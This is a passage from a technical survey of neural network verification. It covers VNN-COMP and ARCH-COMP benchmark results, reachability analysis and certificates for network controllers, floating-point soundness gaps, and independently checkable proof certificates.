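SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of branching because several benchmarks exclude problems that simple bounds can settle.

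### Which benchmarks the tools solved

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks, ordered roughly by the number of inputs that vary. "Solved" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters | Proofs + counterexamples, 2026 | Solved, 2026 | Solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 20 + 12 | 100% | 100% |
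| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 + 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 59 + 1 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 + 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 8 + 12 | 95% | 100% |
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 68 + 12 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 418 + 662 | 100% | 100% |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 + 0 | 100% | 100% |
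| Power grids | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 62 + 6 | 99% | 91% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 + 127 | 84% | 85% |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 + 0 | 62% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 + 33 | 80% | 65% |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 + 29 | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 + 38 | 89% | 88% |
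| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 + 36 | 80% | 96% |
| VGG16 | one pixel to 150,528 values | 138 million | 18 + 0 | 100% | 100% |

On the six benchmarks with two to six varying inputs, α,β-CROWN solved 390 of 391 problems, even though the networks range from 275 parameters to 68 million. On benchmarks with thousands of inputs, results vary widely, and parameter count doesn't explain the differences. The share of problems solved is lowest for transformers with about 70,000 parameters, but it is 100% for VGG16, which has 138 million. Malware classification has about 4,000 inputs, yet SuperSimple solved 99% of the problems without splitting.

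A small network with few inputs can still be too hard for most tools to verify. LSNC-ReLU has six inputs and 275 parameters, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved any of its 68 true properties. Each problem had a time limit of about 27 seconds, and the proofs cover large regions of the state space.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Three tools solved all 186 problems in 2026. The first 45 in the results appear to be one property, that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold, checked on every network. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of these, while Reluplex needed 110 hours for 41 of them in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

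Two tools reported better results than α,β-CROWN, but both results deserve caution. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool solved more than 62%. The people who proposed these problems had filtered out most of those with counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a wrong proof. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 95% of the CIFAR-100 problems, but the organisers counted 19 of its 190 verdicts as wrong when they allowed for small rounding errors.

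### Why solved shares are not a scaling law

The α,β-CROWN team filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks to remove images that plain CROWN could verify, and did much the same for the vision transformers. Success rates on unselected images would be higher, so the table is not a reliable guide to how success declines as inputs or parameters increase.

A 2026 benchmark of classifiers trained for provable robustness shows how large this effect can be. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. About 39% of the images were easy to settle because the classifier got them wrong even when they were unaltered. For the competition, he chose ten images per classifier: two that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer but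 finished, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these problems with about six minutes for each.

Short time limits also lower the shares. The drone proofs that took 22 and 29 hours would have counted as failures in the competition, but a company certifying a product could easily let a proof run for a day.

Counterexamples count as solved problems, so some of the solved shares overstate how much was proved. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the traffic-sign problems in 2026 and 96% in 2025, but all of these results were counterexamples, and no tool proved any traffic-sign property in either year. For the fully connected image classifiers, 127 of the 152 solved problems were counterexamples. Finding one failure is often much easier than ruling out all failures, so an engineer should look at the proofs and the undecided cases separately.

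Comparisons between years are also unreliable because many benchmarks randomly select new problems each time. α,β-CROWN's share on CIFAR-100 rose from 65% to 80%, but the 2026 images were probably easier. NeuralSAT's share also rose, from 56% to 69%, even though its entry lists the same version of its code in both years.

The competition also favours tools whose developers prepare for its benchmarks. Most teams tune their settings to each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 2026 benchmarks. An engineer who runs the same tool with default settings on an unfamiliar network may get worse results.

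## Verifying a controller in a loop over many time steps

When a network controls a physical system, each command affects the next input, so a proof has to cover many steps. The two main methods are reachability analysis and certificates. Reachability analysis encloses every possible trajectory for a fixed number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state that guarantees safety or stability for any number of steps if it meets certain conditions throughout a region of states.

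### One control step at a time

The reachable set contains every state that the system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. Computing this set exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems with network controllers, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does, the answer is "unknown", because the system may be unable to reach the unsafe states.

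Take a cart at position x on a straight track. Once a second, a network with two ReLUs reads x and sets the cart's speed to u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x), which equals −x/2. The cart keeps this speed until the next reading, so it moves from x to x + u. If it starts somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the simplest analysis goes like this:

1. Enclose the starting states in the interval from 0.8 to 1.2.
2. Bound the controller's output. Here u lies between −0.6 and −0.4.
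3. Carry the set through the physics. The new position x + u lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.
4. Check the new set against the unsafe states, and repeat from step 2.

The cart's true position after one second is x/2, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The computed interval is three times as wide because step 3 combines the smallest x with the most negative u, although the controller gives that command only at the largest x. The same error occurs at every step, so the computed width grows by 50% each second while the true width halves. After ten seconds the computed interval is 23 units wide, and the true range is less than 0.0004 units wide.

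Linear bound propagation avoids this error. For positive x both ReLUs are stable, so the tool obtains u = −x/2 and can derive x + u = x/2. Much of the research on reachability aims to preserve this dependence of a command on the state that produced it.

The physics is usually harder to handle than a single addition. Differential equations describe the motion between two readings, and the enclosure has to cover every moment of that motion, since a car could hit something before the next reading. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses CROWN to bound the controller's output at each reading, then a second method to carry the set through the differential equations. The second method treats the command as an extra state variable that stays constant until the next reading.

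### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

The shape of the enclosure determines which links between variables a tool can preserve and how much computation each step takes. A box requires the least computation but preserves none of these links.

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are its generators. In the plane, this is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A linear step is exact and cheap, because the tool only has to multiply c and each generator by a matrix. Each unstable ReLU usually adds a generator, however. A controller with 192 unstable neurons would add 192 generators per step, or 9,600 over 50 steps. Tools therefore merge generators from time to time, which enlarges the set. Some tools use polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the β's and can therefore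 follow curved sets.

A star set uses the same formula but allows any linear inequalities on the β's, so a tool can cut a set exactly where a neuron switches and continue with two stars. The result is exact for ReLU networks, but U unstable neurons can produce 2^U stars in a single step, and each of these can split again in the next. Tools also solve linear programs to find which neurons are unstable. Kaulen and colleagues list two tools that use star sets, nnenum and NNV. NNV runs faster approximate analyses first and the exact one only if they fail.

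A hybrid zonotope combines all the cases in one formula by restricting some coefficients to −1 or 1. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), its complexity grows in proportion to the total number of unstable ReLUs across all time steps. To keep this complexity within a limit, the paper's method replaces some neurons with the triangle relaxation. It scores each neuron by the area of its triangle, −lu/2, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's weighted input.

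A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval containing the remaining error. It suits nonlinear physics because the polynomial records how each later state depends on the starting state. The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 coefficients in four variables and 455 in twelve. At degree 5, a polynomial in twelve variables has up to 6,188. The tool needs one such polynomial for each state variable.

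### How over-approximation compounds

If each step makes the enclosure 10% wider, it is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as wide after 50 steps. The table shows the growth for other rates and numbers of steps.

| Growth per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 145 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 11 times | 4 × 10¹⁰ times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 117 times | 5 × 10²⁰ times |

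A good controller counteracts some of this growth by bringing trajectories closer together. If the true set shrinks by 10% per step and the tool overestimates its width by 10%, the enclosure still shrinks by 1% per step. But once the enclosure starts to grow, the growth tends to accelerate, because a wider set makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bounds on the physics. An enclosure can therefore stay narrow for 20 steps and be too wide to be useful by the 30th.

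Some of the growth in the computed set comes purely from the shape of the enclosure. Suppose the system rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees per step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box each time. Each box is √2 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this "wrapping effect" made errors compound rapidly in methods that simply chained an analysis of the network to an analysis of the physics. Zonotopes avoid it for linear steps because they can rotate with the set.

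A tool can compute a new set after every step and continue from it, or it can analyse k steps as one calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the first method concrete analysis and the second symbolic analysis. Symbolic analysis loses less information, but its calculation contains k copies of the controller. If 20 neurons are unstable in each step, a ten-step calculation has 200 unstable neurons, more than an exact solver can usually handle.

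### Splitting the starting set

The usual remedy for a loose enclosure is to divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. Splitting each of d dimensions into k parts multiplies the work by k^d. With four parts per dimension, there are 256 pieces in four dimensions and about 17 million in twelve.

Splitting alone can't offset compounding growth. To offset a 117-fold increase in width, each dimension would have to be split into about 117 parts, or about 14,000 pieces in two dimensions and 190 million in four. In practice splitting helps more than this, because smaller pieces make fewer neurons unstable, so their width grows more slowly.

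### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with CROWN and the physics with Taylor models. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the controller and Taylor models for the physics. The fourth tool, immrax, combines CROWN with intervals or flat-sided sets.

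The controllers are small, with no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. These are the problems apart from VerticalCAS, an aircraft system, and a pair of navigation controllers:

| Problem | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Width of the starting set | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 20 and 1 for the cars' positions, 0.2 for speeds | 50 (5 s) |
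| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 0.175 and 0.2 | 20 (1 s) |
| TORA (cart with a swinging weight), ReLU | 4 | 3 layers | 0.1 in every state | 20 (20 s) |
| TORA, sigmoid or tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 10 (5 s) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 50 (10 s) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | 0.3 in every state | 20 (1 s) |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | 0.3 in every state | 20 (0.4 s) |
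| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.01 in every state | 30 (3 s) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.8 in six states, the rest fixed | 50 (5 s) |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 1 in six states, the rest fixed | 20 (2 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 36 for positions, 0.56 for velocities | 40 (40 s) |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 0.1 or 0.2 | 500 (10 s) |

The next table gives the results, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no result for the problem.

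| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.12 |
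| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
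| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole | proved from a smaller set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

The quadrotor results depend heavily on the method. The drone has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. Splitting all six varying states into eight parts each would have produced 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of those six states, which has a trillionth of the volume.

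Spacecraft docking has only four state variables, but no tool proved it safe for the full starting set. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, while its enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target. The spacecraft can also start very close to that limit. At the corner of the starting set nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, less than 2% lower. JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds when the range of starting velocities was halved.

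CartPole, which balances a pole on a moving cart, has the longest horizon at 500 steps. To prove that the pole settles, CORA had to reduce each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's result is listed under "Balancing", which is apparently the same problem. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

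A tool can show that a system violates its requirement by finding one run that breaks it, without enclosing the whole starting set. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors. The 12-state airplane took only seconds because one violating run was enough.

The verdicts have barely changed since the previous year, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks. Some proofs are faster. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes, mainly because its developers rewrote the code for Taylor models.

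### Certificates that hold for any length of time

A certificate avoids compounding error because the proof covers only one step, though from every state in a region. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the two conditions for safety. Let V be a function of the state, and consider the region where V(x) ≤ 0:

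- Every state in the region is safe.
- From every state in the region, the next state is also in the region.

If every step from a region ends inside it, a system that starts there stays there forever. Barrier functions separate safe from unsafe states in this way, though their exact conditions vary. For the cart, suppose the track ends at −2 and 2, and take V(x) = |x| − 1. If |x| is at most 1, the next position is at most ½ from zero, so V is then below zero. A cart that starts within 1 of zero therefore never runs off the track.

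A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state x*. V is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For the cart, |x| is a Lyapunov function because it halves each second. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which V must fall by at least 10% per step, apart from a tiny tolerance. Ignoring the tolerance, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps, so such a certificate can also guarantee a deadline.

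Even if V decreases throughout a box, a trajectory might leave the box before V has fallen far. The proof therefore needs a region that trajectories can't leave, such as all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. Since α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, Li and colleagues draw a box around this region and require that, for every x in the box, either V(x) > ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays in the box. They warn that requiring V to decrease in the entire box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

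Verification is also difficult near the target state x*, where both V and its decrease approach zero. This leaves no margin for loose bounds, so a tool that splits the input region might keep splitting forever. Engineers usually allow a small tolerance or exclude a small area around x*. The proof then shows that the system comes close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there.

### Finding a certificate, and the cersyve and LSNC benchmarks

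The first step is to find V. A classic method computes it on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many researchers now train a neural network instead. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains two networks together, one as the controller and the other as the barrier function. A verifier then checks the result, and any counterexample goes back into the training data.

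Yang and colleagues found three obstacles. In spaces with many dimensions, counterexamples are rare and hard to find, yet a single one invalidates the certificate. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified region, and sometimes the region disappeared. Verification is also slow, and could take more than two hours for a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system. Yang and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) because they expected it to outperform more advanced tools on networks this small.

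The cersyve benchmark consists of nine control tasks. Each of its networks combines the certificate, the controller and the physics, and each task includes a certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. VNN-COMP 2026 used 12 of these networks and allowed about 90 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 12, while PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. SuperSimple found every counterexample but proved nothing, so these proofs seem to require splitting even in two to six dimensions.

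The LSNC benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and its six inputs are the drone's state variables. Each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two limits, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A proof for one ring therefore doesn't establish stability for the whole region, which would require rings that together cover every state outside a small area around the target.

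### Choosing between reachable sets and certificates

Reachability analysis suits an existing controller, a task that ends, and a starting set that the engineer can keep small. It can handle a dozen state variables if few of them vary at the start, and it can check requirements that depend on time, such as reaching a height within five seconds. But the proof covers only the period up to a fixed time horizon. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes and the tools prove that the gap remains safe for five seconds, but this doesn't rule out a collision in the sixth.

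Certificates suit systems that run indefinitely and start from a wide range of states, if they have few state variables. According to Yang and colleagues, most existing methods in 2024 worked only for systems with fewer than four. The hardest stability proofs for a six-variable drone still take about a day on a GPU. A failed check shows only that this V doesn't work. The controller may still be safe, and a different V might prove it.

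A certificate would probably suit CartPole better than a 500-step enclosure, because the system has four state variables and the controller should balance the pole indefinitely. The two methods also work together. If reachability analysis shows that every trajectory enters a certified region within 20 steps and stays safe until then, the certificate covers all later steps.

### What the proof assumes about the physics and the sensors

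A closed-loop proof applies to a set of equations, and the ARCH-COMP equations describe vehicles much simpler than real ones. The airplane's equations set mass and gravity to 1 and include no separate model of aerodynamics. The quadrotor's equations leave out wind. The unicycle's equations do include an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration, but JuliaReach treats this error as constant during each run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes partway through.

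The model must also include the controller's timing. The benchmark controllers issue a command at fixed intervals and hold it in between, but immrax can only analyse controllers that react continuously. The single pendulum violates its requirement under continuous control, but the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement when commands are held. (For attitude control, the published table marks immrax's result as a violation, but the accompanying text calls it verified.) A proof for one timing scheme therefore doesn't apply to another, and a real controller whose commands sometimes arrive late would need a model that includes the delay.

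Some models of the controlled system are themselves neural networks. In LSNC, a small ReLU network approximates the drone's equations of motion, so the proof applies to that approximation. Extending the proof to the original equations would require a proven limit e on the network's error in each state variable. If V has a Lipschitz bound L, such an error can raise V by at most Le, so the proof must show that V falls by more than Le at every step.

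The ARCH-COMP controllers also receive the exact state, which no real sensor provides. If the cart's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the cart moves to x/2 plus or minus 0.05. The distance |x| is then certain to decrease only while it is greater than 0.1, so the engineer can prove that the cart gets within any chosen distance of zero greater than 0.1, but no closer. In a reachability proof, the tool has to widen the controller's input range by the sensor error at every step, which adds to the growth of the enclosure. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses controllers that receive uncertain state information. Any such proof still assumes a limit on the error, which a sensor that fails completely will exceed.

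## Checking that the proof holds for the software that runs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the program in the aircraft or car rounds them. The verifier also rounds, and it is a large program that may contain bugs. A "verified" result can therefore be misleading, either because the verifier's proof is wrong or because the proof is correct but applies to a slightly different function from the one that runs.

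### Rounding, order and quantisation

The usual 32-bit floating-point format stores about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can't represent every whole number. If a computer works out 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first step. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, it gets 1 either way.

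A neuron with a thousand inputs adds up a thousand products, so the order of addition can change its output too. Graphics processors add many products in parallel and may group them differently from one run to the next. Compilers and numerical libraries also rearrange sums or substitute faster algorithms. The ONNX file that a verifier reads doesn't necessarily fix the order of operations, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes.

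Rounding can make a property that holds in exact arithmetic fail in the software that runs. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x of about 15.000003, which violates a monotonicity requirement.

Quantisation changes the function more, because it stores weights at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers. A proof about the original network therefore doesn't cover the quantised one. Engineers should verify the quantised network itself, which may be easier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that fixed-point arithmetic can have a bounded rounding error, which allows proofs that hold for the deployed program. Sums of integers also come out the same in any order, unless an intermediate result is too large to store.

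A safety margin can absorb ordinary rounding errors. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which it adds them. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the error is far below a millionth, so y ≤ 1.2 still holds when the exact maximum is 1. The claim y ≤ 1 has no margin and would need a separate check. Larger networks need a larger margin. For a neuron that adds a thousand numbers of size up to 1, the error bound is about 0.06, although the actual error is usually much smaller.

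### Networks that behave differently after deployment

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit this gap. They searched for inputs to a trained network that broke robustness claims a complete verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

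Many verifiers account for their own rounding, but Szász and colleagues proved that such a verifier's bounds can contain the exact real-number output and still miss an output that the deployed program can produce. To demonstrate this, they built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers, using the same weights. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on a GPU when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

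They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision. Of the three tests that depended on order, all ten configurations passed the easiest and failed the hardest.

Someone has to design such a network deliberately, so these results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained one. They matter most when the network comes from a supplier the buyer can't fully trust. The general error bound would give some warning, because it becomes large when huge numbers cancel. For the three-number sum above, the bound is about 6, while the result is 0 or 1.

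Szász and colleagues also note that the problem is manageable when the deployed program always uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations. A verifier that computes its bounds in exactly the same way then covers the program's output. A small controller on a simple processor may meet this condition, but a program on a GPU often won't.

### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

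Differences between machines also affect ordinary benchmarks. In November, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier competitions. They scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it, and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

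The table shows how many verdicts in the regular track were wrong under each of the two rules, along with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. The counts include cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
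| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Each additional error under the 2025 tolerance was a claimed proof that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. These counterexamples contradicted 382 of the 1,122 accepted "proofs" from SobolBox, which samples instead of proving. Agate is an early prototype that received no credit for any counterexample in 2026, so many of its 955 errors may be missing counterexamples rather than false proofs.

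Some of the proofs rejected because of the tolerance may have been correct. In the two-neuron network, y never exceeds 1, so y ≤ 1.0000005 is true. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the organisers would still have accepted the input (1, 1), where y = 1, as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules fix this. The input must satisfy the property's input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it on a CPU with a fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't make another tool's proof count as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so a verdict very close to the limit may still depend on the machine.

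### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

The organisers can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a transformer benchmark for which no tool had found a counterexample, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deal with this by training networks that contain known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the allowed range and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. Each round of training uses attack points from up to 300 recent rounds, because otherwise the network tends to become vulnerable again to earlier attacks. They then discard any planted counterexample that stronger attacks can find.

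The result is 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The counterexamples are hard to find because they lie very close to correctly classified inputs, on average less than 0.001 away per input value in the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined. The set also includes ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The version in the 2025 competition leaves these problems out.

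α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten of the false properties when they split on neurons. Both tools used the same software library to compute bounds, and that library assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. When the assumption failed, it returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29 false properties, possibly because of a problem in how it used Gurobi. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs from PyRAT or Marabou's 2024 version, though passing such a test doesn't prove that a tool is sound.

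### Verifying the source code

A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers can analyse C code with its actual number formats and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

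The benchmark contains 450 true and 462 false properties. For functions with one 32-bit input, the researchers could establish the right answer by trying every value. They designed other problems with known answers and took 331 from the VNN-COMP competition. They dropped two more competition properties because the known counterexamples no longer caused a violation after conversion to C. For those reported as true, they had to trust the competition's tools.

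Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The share solved fell sharply from parts of networks to whole networks:

| Programs | Number | Average share solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% |
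| Small networks built for the benchmark (four types) | 380 | 6–10% |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | 3% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% |

The last two groups come from VNN-COMP. They range from 64 to 512 neurons, which is at the upper limit of what these tools can handle, according to the study. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 controller problems, and no other tool solved any.

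CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and it proved 76 of the 450 true properties, more than any other tool. Its 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Source-level proof is therefore realistic for an activation function or a very small layer, but not yet for most controllers.

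Calls to the standard math library add another difficulty, because its functions may round differently on different systems. When the researchers supplied the library's source code along with each program, CBMC's false alarms on the affected programs almost disappeared.

### Certificates that a simpler program can check

A proof certificate allows a second program to check a result without trusting the verifier. If a property is false, the counterexample serves this purpose, since, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes, anyone can run it through the network. For a true property, the certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem, together with the arithmetic that rules out a violation in each. For y ≤ 1.2 in the two-neuron network, it could contain:

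| Case | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives z₂ ≤ 1, so the second ReLU outputs at most 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| First on, second off | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1; add x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| Both on | y = 2x₁ − 1; add twice x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is right. It doesn't need to search, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that it doesn't need division either, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

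The same paper explains why certificates can become very large. If every true property had a reasonably short certificate, NP would equal coNP. Whether it does is a major open question in complexity theory, and most researchers expect that it doesn't. The drone proof in the section on branch and bound examined 1.1 billion cases. At one kilobyte per case, a certificate listing them all would take up about 1.1 terabytes.

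*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name, based on Marabou, that produces some of the most detailed certificates. The tool writes them in a standard format that an independent checker, Carcara, can read. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID, though nobody has formally verified it. More than 99% of the certificates passed. PICID gave one wrong result, and the certificate showed which steps might have caused it.

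PICID's certificates don't cover the simplifications it makes to the network before the search starts, and they can contain "holes", which are steps the tool marks as unproved. PICID also supports only ReLU networks. NeuralSAT's certificates are more compact but omit more detail, and its checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Marabou's original checker does too, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

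*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The checker itself can therefore be proved correct, but this usually makes it slower. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural networks, and it works only for small ones because it doesn't support basic optimisations. Existing tools also can't certify proofs that replace the network with a simpler approximation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes adding a second proof that the approximation is valid.

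VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. Even a perfect PICID certificate covers only real-number arithmetic, so it protects against a faulty verifier but not against rounding in the deployed program.

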